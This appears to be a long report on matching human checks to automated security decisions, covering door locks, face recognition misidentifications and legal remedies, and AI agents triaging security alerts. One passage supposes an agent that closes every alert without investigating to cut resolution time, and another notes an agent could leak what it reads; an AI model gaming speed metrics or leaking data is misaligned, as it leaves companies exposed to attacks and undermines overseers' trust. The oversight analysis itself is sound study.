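An alert can also lead to a door being locked or unlocked, and the right choice depends partly on what the door does when its power or controller fails. A *fail-safe* lock opens when the power fails. Electromagnetic locks are fail-safe because the magnet holds the door only while current flows. A *fail-secure* lock stays locked because it needs power to release the latch. The names refer to the safety of the people inside and the security of whatever the lock protects.

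Fire rules favour free exit because people in smoke may have only minutes to get out, and a crowd pressing against a door can't stop to look for a badge. In 1911 a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 people, some of them behind an exit that managers kept locked, reportedly to prevent theft. Rules in many countries now generally require that people can leave without a key or special knowledge. American codes let some buildings delay an exit door for 15 seconds while an alarm sounds, which gives staff time to reach a shoplifter, but the door must release at once if the fire alarm goes off or the power fails.

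A door can often meet both needs, because entry and exit can be controlled separately. A fail-secure lock with an ordinary mechanical handle on the inside keeps strangers out during a power cut and still lets everyone leave. Stairwells are harder, since people who encounter smoke on the way down may need to go back through a door onto another floor.

An intruder can exploit a fail-safe lock by cutting the power or setting off the fire alarm. A backup battery can keep the door locked during an ordinary power cut, provided that the fire alarm still releases it. To guard against an intruder setting off the alarm, a company can post someone at the entrance during evacuations or put a second lock on the room that holds the valuables. It shouldn't ask a guard to confirm the fire before the exits open, because keeping a door locked by mistake could kill people, whereas the company may only lose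 some laptops if one opens by mistake.

### A network that locks out its own repairers

Many doors now check badges against a list on a server, so a network failure can stop them from working. On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. During routine maintenance, Facebook's engineers ran a command to assess the capacity of the network connecting its data centres. The command disconnected the data centres, and an auditing tool that should have blocked it failed to do so because of a bug. Facebook's name servers, which tell other computers where to find its sites, could no longer reach the data centres and withdrew their own addresses from the internet.

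The failure also disabled internal tools that engineers normally use to fix such problems. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down and the equipment was hard to modify even once they were inside. News reports at the time said that employees' badges had stopped opening doors at other Facebook buildings.

Santosh Janardhan, who ran Facebook's infrastructure, wrote the next day that he thought much better day-to-day security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. That is reasonable for a data centre, where the delay mostly means lost money and inconvenience, but it would be a bad trade-off for a hospital's medicine store.

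A buyer can make the trade-off less severe. Each door controller can keep its own copy of the list of valid badges, so that the door works without the network. The copy may be out of date, so an employee dismissed that morning might still get in, but the controller could refresh it every few minutes to limit this. The company also needs a mechanical key for the rooms that hold its network equipment, and someone nearby with the authority to use it. Unplugging the network for ten minutes during a quiet afternoon will show whether the arrangement works.

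### Patrol robots

Pressing a help button also raises an alert, and that alert can fail to bring help. In 2019 a woman in Huntington Park, California, ran to the police department's patrol robot and pressed its emergency button to report a nearby fight. NBC News reported that the robot told her to step out of the way and later continued on its route. The police chief said the button was not yet connected to his department and calls went to the manufacturer, Knightscope. She would have been safer without the button, because she would have phoned the police straight away.

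Unlike cameras, robots can also injure people. In 2016 the parents of a 16-month-old boy said a Knightscope robot at a California shopping centre had knocked him down and run over his foot. The company said the robot had swerved to avoid him and that he had run into it. A machine that moves among children has to stop itself, because no remote operator could react quickly enough.

### Matching the check to the action

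The human check an action needs depends on how much harm the action does if the alert is false and when it becomes irreversible. The check should come before the action becomes irreversible, and it should be stricter when the potential harm is greater. If the action does little harm and stays easy to undo, as when software disconnects a laptop from a network, a person can check it afterwards.

Locking a school's outer doors usually belongs in that group. Omnilert claimed its software could automatically trigger responses such as locking doors or notifying police, according to Center Maryland's *Baltimore County Schools adds $2.66M technology purporting to detect guns using AI* (2023). If the doors still open from the inside, a false alarm leaves a few people waiting outside until a reviewer cancels it. If the gun is real, locking the doors immediately could keep the attacker out, but it could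 also trap a student outside with him, so someone at the entrance needs the power to let people in. The interruptions look tolerable. If Baltimore County's "thousands" of alerts over two years were 5,000, each of its 165 schools would have locked its doors about 15 times a year on average.

Sending armed police can do far more harm, but it can be reversed until the officers arrive. At Kenwood the review took two minutes, and police took six to reach the school after the principal's report. Officers could therefore set off at the first alert and turn back if reviewers cancelled it, which would save two minutes in a real attack. But this would also send police to many false alarms, and students' safety would depend on the cancellation reaching every car, the step that failed at Kenwood. Until a district has shown in drills that its cancellations get through, a trained reviewer should confirm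 the gun before anyone sends police. Officers then need to make their own check at the scene. The Lawyers' Committee argues that an AI alert alone should never justify a stop or search, and that police should not detain students simply for being near someone in the picture.

Taking a child for a psychiatric evaluation against her will is hard to undo once it has begun. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 alerts over four years from Gaggle, software that scans what students write on school accounts. Fortune (2025) reports that these led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts. Some of those children may be alive because they were hospitalised, but the count doesn't show how many of the 72 hospitalisations were necessary. A flagged message is weak evidence because it could be a joke, a song lyric or homework. Someone qualified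 should therefore speak to the child, and normally to a parent, before anyone takes her away. If she has written that she has already swallowed pills, someone should call an ambulance first and have that conversation while it is on its way.

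## Giving people a way to contest an automated security decision

Some wrong decisions get past every check, and the person affected may be the only one who knows about the error. *Contestability* is that person's ability to challenge a decision and have it corrected. To do this, they need to know that a machine was involved and why it flagged them. Someone has to keep the evidence, and someone with the power to reverse the decision has to review the case by a deadline. The operator then has to correct the underlying record, or the same error will happen again. Customers of the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid had almost none of these protections.

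### Rite Aid's false matches

From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used face recognition to spot people it had previously suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the system ran in hundreds of stores and produced thousands of false matches. Rite Aid had filled its database with tens of thousands of pictures, many of poor quality, from store cameras, employees' phones and news stories. The software sometimes matched customers with people whose pictures came from incidents thousands of miles away. Acting on false matches, staff followed customers, searched them, told them to leave, called the police, and accused some of wrongdoing in front of friends or family.

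According to the complaint, Rite Aid didn't tell customers about the system and discouraged employees from mentioning it. A customer whom staff threw out couldn't dispute the match because she didn't know there had been one. The company also had no procedure for tracking false matches, so it couldn't learn from them. When it moved to software that let employees report a "bad match", it didn't make sure they used the feature.

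Rite Aid settled, but told reporters that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations. The company said it had run a pilot in a limited number of stores and ended it more than three years earlier (Fierce Healthcare, *Rite Aid's 'reckless' use of AI facial recognition tech earns 5-year ban*).

The settlement barred Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in March 2024, also set out how the company would have to handle complaints about any other system that used customers' faces, voices or movements for security. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, so its customers will probably never use the procedure, but other shops could copy most of it.

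### One shopper's challenge

Suppose a supermarket's camera software flags a shopper because it has matched her with someone who stole from another branch. A guard tells her to leave, even though she has never been to that branch.

Unless someone tells her about the software, she may think the guard took a dislike to her and complain about him. The FTC's order requires written notice before staff act on a match or, if that isn't feasible, as they act. The notice must give the time and place of the match, what staff did, how that relates to the match, and where to complain. A guard could give this notice on a printed card. The order makes an exception for safety, which would cover a guard facing someone with a knife.

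A shopper removed because of a face match needs reasons detailed enough to answer. She can't answer "your face matched our database", but if the shop tells her that the match concerns a theft of razor blades in Leeds at 3 p.m. on 12 November, she can show that she was at work. The FTC's order doesn't guarantee her this detail. It requires the company to describe the incident to people whose pictures it adds to the database, but she isn't one of them, and her notice need only explain how the match led to her removal.

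She also needs the evidence kept until someone examines it: the picture from the door, the picture it matched, the score, and any footage of the theft in Leeds. Many shops record over their footage after about a month, so the system should save a copy of the evidence as soon as the guard acts. A tamper-evident log can show whether anyone has altered that copy since.

The duty manager should be able to let the shopper back in at the door. If she complains in writing, her complaint should go to a reviewer who took no part in the original decision and whose bonus doesn't depend on reducing theft. Since people are poor at comparing strangers' faces, the reviewer should rely mainly on new information, such as her work rota. The order requires the company to investigate each complaint but doesn't require an independent reviewer.

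The company must confirm receipt of a complaint within seven days and give a written answer within another 30, stating whether the match was wrong and how it reached that conclusion. Thirty-seven days may be reasonable for an investigation, but it is a long time to keep someone out of the only pharmacy in town. The shop could admit the person during the investigation, since at worst it would be letting in one thief whom its staff already know to watch.

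The right correction depends on the cause of the error. If the picture from Leeds is blurred, the shop should delete it. The FTC's order requires a monthly review that removes pictures linked to two or more wrong results, so a bad picture could stay until it had harmed a second person. One proven error seems enough reason to check a picture.

The problem is harder to fix when the entry is a sharp picture of a real thief who looks like the shopper. If the shop keeps it, the software may flag the shopper every week. The shop could require a higher match score for that entry or, with her consent, store her picture too, so that the software can check which of the two women a new image resembles more. She may reasonably refuse to put her face in a database just to shop there. If nothing else works, the shop should delete the thief's entry, because it can watch for thieves in other ways and the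 shopper has no other way to stop being flagged.

### Correct matches and wrong accusations

Face recognition software can identify someone correctly and still lead staff to eject them for something they didn't do. In May and June 2025, two Home Bargains shops in the Manchester area told Danielle Horan to leave. The BBC reported that she had been accused of stealing about £10 worth of toilet rolls and put on a watchlist run by Facewatch, a company that supplies face recognition to retailers. She learned this only after repeatedly contacting both companies. Once she knew the accusation, she checked her bank account and found that she had paid. Facewatch then confirmed that she had stolen nothing.

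The match was correct in Horan's case, so a more accurate algorithm or a second person comparing the faces would not have helped her. She needed to know what she was accused of. Her case also shows why adding someone to a shared watchlist needs a stricter test than having a guard watch them. One shop's mistake can affect how other shops treat a customer, and deleting the entry at the first shop doesn't fix this unless it is deleted at the others too.

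In early 2026, staff at a Sainsbury's in south London ejected Warren Rajah after an alert about a different man. Sainsbury's said that the software had worked and staff had approached the wrong person. According to news reports, Rajah had to send a photograph and a copy of his passport to Facewatch, the company whose system had issued the alert, to learn that he wasn't on its list. The shop needed to change how its staff identify the person an alert refers to, since no database entry needed correcting. Rajah needed a quicker way to clear his name than giving Facewatch more personal data.

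### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. Face recognition software had matched a still from the shop's cameras to his old driving licence photograph. A detective then put his picture in a photo lineup, and a security contractor who had seen only a recording of the theft picked him out.

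The lineup added very little independent evidence. If a face search returns an innocent lookalike, a witness who sees him beside five random people will probably choose him too. The magistrate who approved the arrest could not correct for this. Williams's lawsuit alleged that omissions in the detective's warrant application had misled the magistrate, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

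The city settled in June 2024 without admitting liability. It paid $300,000, as reported in ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, and accepted new rules that a federal court can enforce until June 2028. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) includes the full text. Its main limits are these:

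- Police may not arrest anyone, or request a warrant, on the basis of a face match alone or a match plus a lineup. They need independent, reliable evidence, such as DNA or phone records.
- Before a photo lineup, a supervisor must confirm that there is evidence against the suspect besides the match. The witness must have seen the suspect in person, and the officer who shows the photographs must not know which one is the suspect's.
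- A second examiner and a supervisor must agree with a match before investigators receive it, and two commanding officers must approve any arrest that follows.
- Police may search for a face only when investigating certain violent crimes or the most serious home invasions. A theft of watches from a shop would not qualify.

The settlement also gives the accused information they can use to contest a match. Investigators must send prosecutors a report containing the original picture, any edits, and anything that makes the match less reliable, such as poor light. The report must also state how many other photographs of the same person the database holds. If the database holds eight and the search found only one of them similar to the thief, the other seven are evidence against the match. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that police and prosecutors must tell defence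 lawyers when they have used face recognition as evidence. This matters early in a case because, as Williams's lawyer Phil Mayor told ABC News, people charged after a match and a lineup often face heavy pressure to plead guilty.

People who never complained may also benefit. Detroit agreed to audit every arrest and arrest warrant that followed a face match between February 2017 and August 2023, and to notify prosecutors of any that lacked independent evidence.

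The rules on keeping records are weaker, requiring the department to keep its log of searches for only a year. The search that led to Williams took place in March 2019, police arrested him ten months later, and he sued in April 2021. Under a one-year limit, the log could have been deleted a year before he sued.

New York police repeated Detroit's mistake in April 2025, when they arrested Trevis Williams (no relation to Robert) after a face match and a photo lineup. The New York Times reported that he was about eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim had described, and that his phone's location put him about 12 miles away. He spent more than two days in jail, and prosecutors dropped the case in July. Detroit's rules would have required more evidence before the arrest, and the phone record that cleared him was the obvious evidence to check.

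### What the law requires in December 2026

Few of these protections are general legal rights. The table lists the main European and British provisions and their status.

| Provision | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Article 22 | Limits on significant decisions made solely by automated means | Applies since May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Notice of such decisions, human intervention and a way to contest them | Apply since 5 February 2026 |
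| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic logs in high-risk systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight of high-risk systems, with a two-person check for some face recognition | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the system's role in a decision | Formally applies since 2 August 2026, but its effect is uncertain |

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has given explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The rules are stricter for data that identifies people by their faces. Police forces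 come under a separate directive with a similar rule.

The word "solely" lets a shop argue that the guard made the decision to eject someone, even if he always acts on the system's alerts. The EU's Court of Justice weakened that argument in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it. The same reasoning could cover a face match that guards nearly always follow.

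The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22. It generally permits significant automated decisions if the organisation tells people about the decisions and allows them to make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, including faces used for identification. The act treats a decision as solely automated if it had no "meaningful" human involvement, so a guard who presses "confirm" without looking shouldn't count as involved. Police may skip the safeguards for reasons such as national security or protecting an investigation, but a person must then properly reconsider the decision as soon as practicable. Since June 2026, organisations have also had to give people a way to complain about how their personal data is used, and acknowledge complaints within 30 days.

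The EU's AI Act would do more for the shopper, but its most useful parts don't apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the act, citing late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The amendment postponed the main obligations for high-risk uses, such as face recognition and policing, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

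When Article 12 takes effect, a system that identifies people in a crowd by their faces will have to log when it was in use, which database it searched, which images produced a match and who verified the result. Article 14 will require that overseers be able to understand, override and stop such a system. It will also bar anyone from acting on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

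That two-person check has large exceptions. It doesn't cover one-to-one matching, so passport gates and most badge doors fall outside it. EU or national law can waive it for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can lead to arrest or deportation, yet a supermarket could end up with a stricter duty than the police. Even where the check applies, the same lookalike may fool both people.

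Article 86 gives people affected by a high-risk system's decision the right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that, unlike Article 22, it applies even when a person made the final decision. The amendment did not postpone the chapter containing Article 86, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the act's general start date is still 2 August 2026. But the amendment did postpone the rule that defines which systems are high-risk, so a company could argue that no system is legally high-risk, and nobody can claim an explanation, until December 2027. Unless a court settles the point, it is safer to answer such requests, and being unable to explain a decision is a problem even if the right does not yet apply.

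Older products may also be exempt. Cuatrecasas explains that a supplier that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling it without meeting the new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A private buyer, such as a shop, that wants Article 12's logs should therefore require them in its contract.

### British rulings on live face recognition

In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because its policy didn't make clear who could be on a watchlist or where officers could place the cameras. In April 2026 the High Court reached the opposite conclusion about the Metropolitan Police.

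The two claimants were Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. In February 2024 the Met's cameras near London Bridge matched Thompson with a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers questioned Thompson, asked him to prove his identity and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints, according to the High Court of Justice's *Summary of judgment Thompson and Carlo v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (2026).

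Thompson and Carlo argued that the Met's policy left officers too free to choose where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The court disagreed. The policy allows cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in operations to protect events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests a wanted person will appear. It also sets rules for watchlists and requires officers to weigh the effect on people's rights before each deployment. Thompson and Carlo said they planned to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*.

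The ruling did not decide whether officers had treated Thompson lawfully, because it concerned a policy the Met adopted seven months after they stopped him. The Met paid him a settlement of undisclosed size. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues list other questions the case left open, including whether the system discriminates by race and whether officers follow the policy in practice. They also note that the police routinely delete watchlists after an operation, so nobody can later check how officers compiled a list or whether the cameras missed anyone on it. Deletion protects the people on the list, but a sealed copy that only an inspector could open would protect them almost as well.

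Neither the ruling nor the money prevents the same error from happening again, because Thompson still resembles his brother. He told the court he was afraid of another false match. If both men agree, the Met could add a note to the brother's entry that he has a lookalike relative and that officers should end the stop when shown any ordinary proof of identity.

### When a human check protects the system

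Almost all these laws rely on a person to catch the machine's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that do so. Some restrict decisions made without a person, others stress that staff may overrule the software, and others require staff involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them assume people can tell an algorithm's good advice from its bad advice, which people have mostly done badly in experiments.

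He argues that such rules can then cause harm themselves. An agency that could not justify letting a flawed algorithm decide can adopt it anyway by promising that staff will check the results. When the algorithm fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the staff.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human operator nearest an automated system absorbs that blame, even if they had little control over what happened. This protects the technology and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. The Uber crash in Tempe ended much like this. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2023 the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment.

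Elish's argument doesn't excuse everyone who works with a machine. After face recognition led to another wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed poor investigative work instead of the software. He was partly right, because a detective has days to look for other evidence, while a safety driver has only seconds to brake. But his department had trained its detectives and approved their methods, so it deserved some of the blame too.

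Green proposes moving the main check from the individual to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. This would put the burden of proof on the people who choose the system, but it would be slow, and excessive for something as minor as controlling access to an office. A public body's approval could also make a bad system seem legitimate, as Green thinks human oversight does, especially if nobody checked the results afterwards.

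A law can also require evidence, once a system is in use, that oversight works. The FTC's order comes close to this by requiring yearly tests in realistic conditions that account for what the staff do, and yearly reviews of how they responded to matches. The company must stop using a system if it lacks sound scientific evidence that the results are likely to be accurate. Article 14 of the AI Act requires much less, because a system can comply by making oversight possible even if nobody has shown that overseers catch its errors.

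Green's criticism applies less when the affected person challenges a decision, because she adds information. Horan's bank record and Trevis Williams's phone record settled questions that further study of the photographs would not have. But complaints reveal only a fraction of the errors. Suppose a chain of shops wrongly ejects 200 people in a year, 100 of them learn that software was involved, and ten of those complain. Even if reviewers decide nine of the ten complaints correctly, they will correct only nine of the 200 errors. The chain would need an audit like Detroit's to find the rest.

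### When the reasons are secret

Security services have a serious case for refusing to explain some decisions. If an agency tells a man that it stopped him because of a meeting in a particular flat, he may work out who informed on him. Several harmless-looking answers can together reveal how the agency works. If the agency tells everyone who isn't on a watchlist that they aren't on it, anyone who gets no answer knows that he is, so the agency has to refuse to answer everybody, including the innocent.

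That refusal can hide ordinary mistakes. In 2004 an FBI agent ticked the wrong boxes on a form and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford who was not a threat, on the American No Fly List. Police handcuffed her at San Francisco airport the following January. The government resisted her lawsuit for years, partly by claiming that the information was secret, and the error came out only around the time of the trial in 2013.

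The argument for hiding whether someone is on a list also weakens once the list has visibly affected them, because a person who can't board any flight already suspects the reason. After a court ruled in 2014 that the No Fly List's complaint procedure was inadequate, the US government began telling citizens and permanent residents who had been refused boarding whether they were on the list. In some cases it also gave them an unclassified summary of the reasons, and it could still keep its sources secret.

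Britain uses *special advocates*, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret evidence and argue for the excluded person in a closed hearing. After seeing the evidence, an advocate generally can't discuss the case with the person she represents without permission. This means she can't simply ask him where he was on the evening of an alleged meeting, though she can still spot errors in the documents, such as a form with the wrong boxes ticked. In 2009 Britain's highest court reduced this problem for terrorism suspects under control orders, which restricted where they could go and whom they could meet. It ruled that suspects must be told enough of the case against them to instruct their advocates, even if the government would rather drop the evidence than reveal it.

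Lighter versions exist for less sensitive decisions. In Britain, if the police refuse to tell someone what data they hold on them, that person can ask the data protection regulator to check whether the refusal was lawful. Companies that claim trade secrets get less deference. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company can't avoid explaining an automated decision just by calling its method a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. A supermarket has no informants to protect, so it can almost always tell a shopper which theft it suspects them of.

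## Automating computer security work

Many computer security decisions, such as disconnecting a laptop, are easy to reverse, and intruders on a network move much faster than thieves in a shop. Companies therefore have good reason to let machines decide more in computer security than in physical security.

### Inside a security operations centre

A security operations centre receives alerts from software that monitors a company's computers, accounts and network traffic. In *triage*, an analyst spends a few minutes on each alert and either closes it or passes it on. More experienced colleagues then *investigate* the alerts passed on, working out what happened, which machines the intruder has reached and whether the intruder is still there. *Containment* stops the damage from spreading, for example by disconnecting a laptop or suspending an account. Mistakes in triage are the hardest to catch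 because often nobody looks at a closed alert again.

The best-known figure about this work is in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' *99% False Positives* (2022). They surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 analysts, so the figure reflects what analysts told them, not a count of alerts. Many of the alarms that analysts complained about were *benign triggers*, in which a rule correctly detects something unusual that turns out to be legitimate, such as an administrator logging in to forty servers in ten minutes to install updates.

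*CORTEX* (2025), which describes centres that receive tens of thousands of alerts a day, cites the 99% alongside industry reports of 40% to 45% false positives. The figures may differ partly because some people count benign triggers as false positives and others don't. A better detector can't remove these triggers, because the administrator's logins look like an intruder's. Someone has to find out whether she had planned the updates.

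### Triage by AI agents

Older triage software applies a fixed procedure to every alert, whereas an AI agent can choose what to look up next. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested how well agents do this. They replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a multi-step attack, and collected the alerts that activity triggered. Each agent received one alert at a time from a sample of 1,247, of which 225 belonged to the attack. It could search the surrounding records before dismissing the alert or passing it to an analyst.

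Five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning were tested, and the best missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst 70.2%. One reason was that the agents treated an empty search as a sign that the alert was harmless. When their searches returned no records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts, although an agent can also find nothing because it searched the wrong hour or the wrong machine.

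Agents became less accurate when asked to review their own decisions. In one design, the review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. In another, it corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. The agents also made about as many searches before dismissing an alert as before passing it on, although a wrong dismissal lets the attack continue.

Tsegai and colleagues then built AIDA, a system that divides the work among several agents. The Strategist gathers evidence and commits to a decision. The Adversary, working independently of the Strategist's reasoning, looks for contradictions and gaps. The Judge weighs the two, demands stronger evidence for a dismissal, and can order another round of searches. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs.

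The sample makes AIDA's result less impressive than it looks. Two detection rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that passed on only the alerts from those two rules would have raised no false alarms and missed five attack alerts, while AIDA missed seven. Nobody could have chosen that filter without already knowing which alerts were attacks, and on another network the same rules would also react to ordinary broken links. Still, most of the attack alerts came from an intruder scanning a website, and only two came from the intruder gaining higher privileges, which is far more dangerous. The test is good evidence that AIDA's design beats the other five, but weak evidence that it would catch a subtle intruder.

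AIDA wrongly passed on about a dozen of the 1,022 harmless alerts. If it did as well in a centre with 10,000 alerts a day, ten of them real, analysts would receive a little over 100 false alarms and nearly all of the real alerts. Most of the alerts they received would still be false because real attacks are so rare, but a small team could read them all.

Smaller tests provide much weaker evidence. The triage agent in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* had read-only access to records and judged all six of its test alerts correctly, including four real threats. An agent that misses half of all threats would still catch all four about 6% of the time, so a buyer shouldn't put much weight on a vendor's demonstration of that size.

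### How analysts use AI

Analysts have mostly used AI to understand what they are looking at, while keeping the decisions for themselves. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of one organisation, in which 45 analysts sent 3,090 questions to GPT-4 over ten months. Analysts averaged only about seven questions a month each, although some used it regularly. About 31% of the questions were requests to explain, analyse or write computer commands, and 22% were about writing and editing text. GPT-4 is now an old model, so analysts with today's agents may well delegate more.

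An AI can also summarize security incidents. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) cites an experiment with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries that the AI wrote alone often omitted critical details or contained errors. Summaries that analysts and AI wrote together were easier to read and could save effort. Omissions are more dangerous than errors because a manager can't tell from a fluent summary that it leaves out a second infected computer. Linking each statement to the original records helps her find errors, but to find omissions, someone has to compare the summary with the full list of machines and accounts involved.

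In interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), 25 practitioners said that conventional tools overwhelm them with false positives, but that as they delegate more to language models, they worry more about missing attacks by relying on the models too much. Results from Tsegai and colleagues suggest that this worry is justified.

Rechecking a random sample of dismissed alerts would rarely catch an agent's mistakes. With ten real alerts a day and a 3.1% miss rate, an agent would wrongly dismiss about one every three days. An analyst who rechecked 100 of the roughly 9,900 alerts dismissed each day would find such a mistake about once a year. Seeded tests would reveal the problem much sooner.

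The right answer to an alert also changes over time. If a company opens an office in Brazil, logins from São Paulo that used to be suspicious become routine. *REFINE* (2026) argues that existing triage systems mostly handle such changes with fixed policies, and it cites interviews in which managers and analysts disagreed about how their own centre should work. People can work with such a disagreement for years, but a company that automates triage has to settle it, or its agent will apply the view of whoever configured it.

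There is less evidence about how automation affects analysts' skills. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) observes that most evaluations measure how well a system performs, not how it changes analysts' decisions and accountability. Junior analysts could plausibly lose the routine work they learn from, but nobody seems to have measured this loss yet.

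Vendors prefer to measure speed. In ASIS International's *Human and Tech Collaboration*, Jordan Hill, co-founder of the security software company HiveWatch, writes that some physical security teams have cut the time they take to resolve alarms by more than 90%. An agent could cut that time even further by closing every alert immediately without investigating it.

### When an attack is faster than approval

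Speed still matters, above all in containment. CrowdStrike, which sells intrusion-detection software, said in its *2025 Global Threat Report* that after breaking into one computer, criminals took 48 minutes on average to reach another, and the fastest took 51 seconds. An analyst who opens a request for approval after ten minutes would be in time for the average intruder but not the fastest. AI may shorten these times further. In November 2025 Anthropic said it had stopped the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune.

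Asking for approval more often doesn't give people more control. Suppose an agent handles 100 alerts in an eight-hour shift and takes 30 steps on each. If it asks before every step, the analyst receives 3,000 requests, or about one every ten seconds. She can't consider them properly, so she learns to approve them automatically. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as approval fatigue. The effect is the same as letting the agent act without asking, except that the log shows she approved every step.

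Attackers already exploit this habit. In September 2022, someone who had an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in. Each attempt sent a request to the contractor's phone, and eventually the contractor accepted one. Microsoft has since changed its login app so that people must type in a number from the login screen, which only the person logging in can see. An agent's approval screen could similarly make the analyst type the name of the machine she is about to disconnect. That would slow her down, so it works only if requests are rare.

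A company can make approval requests rare by approving some kinds of action in advance. If 28 of the agent's 30 steps only read records, and the company allows those without asking, the analyst gets 200 requests a shift instead of 3,000. But an agent that can also send messages outside the company could leak what it reads.

The table compares three arrangements, using the example of an infected laptop.

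| | Approve each action | Approve a class of actions in advance | Act first, then reverse mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people decide | Whether to disconnect this laptop | Which machines the agent may disconnect, and how many | Whether to keep or undo the disconnection |
| Time to containment | Minutes, or until someone wakes up | Seconds | Seconds |
| Main danger | Routine clicking | A case that the rule did not foresee | Harm that nobody can undo |
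| Best suited to | Wiping a server | Disconnecting staff laptops | Blocking a web address |

Software developers have moved along a similar path. In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) describe six levels of autonomy for agents that write software. At level 3, a person approves individual commands or risky steps. At level 4, the person approves only the finished result, and at level 5 only the policies that govern the agent, plus any exceptions. They warn that from level 4 up, a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone has checked it.

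Advance approval should include a limit. For example, an agent could be told to "disconnect any staff laptop that is rapidly encrypting shared files, up to 20 an hour, but never a server." This gives it enough freedom to stop most ransomware outbreaks. Without the hourly limit, a faulty rule could disconnect the whole company, and so could an attacker who learned how to trigger the rule. When the agent reaches the limit, it has to call a person.

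Letting an agent act before human review works when its mistakes are both minor and reversible. If an agent disconnects 50 laptops a week, 45 of them wrongly, and each mistake interrupts one employee for 20 minutes, the company loses 15 hours of work a week. It might accept that loss to stop five intruders early. If the agent instead disconnected servers with 200 users each, the same number of mistakes would lose 3,000 hours.

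The company also has to decide what happens if nobody reviews the disconnection. Reconnecting a laptop automatically after an hour lets an employee whose laptop wasn't infected get back to work, but it also lets a real infection back onto the network. A laptop should probably stay disconnected until someone has looked at it, while a hospital might want its records system reconnected automatically unless an analyst objects. Reconnecting a system doesn't undo harm that happened while it was offline, such as harm to a patient whose nurse couldn't open his allergy record in time.

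These arrangements work best together. An agent can take reversible actions within limits that people have approved, while an analyst approves each irreversible one. The analyst then has few enough requests to think about each one.

### The CrowdStrike outage

Rollback also works only if the machine can still receive the correction. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a routine update to its software on customers' Windows computers, and Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers crashed each time they restarted, before they could download the corrected version, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

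In its analysis of the cause, published that August, CrowdStrike explained that the update made the software look for a 21st value in a list that held 20. Such an error can crash any program, and because this program ran in the core of Windows, it crashed the whole computer. An automatic check should have rejected the update, but CrowdStrike had written the check on the same assumption that there would be 21 values.

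The company already released new versions of the program in stages, and customers could choose to delay them. But it sent this type of update, which tells the program how to recognise new attacks, to all customers at once.

In a *staged release*, an update goes to a small group of machines first, and the supplier extends it only if they keep working. For example:

1. The supplier installs the update on its own computers.
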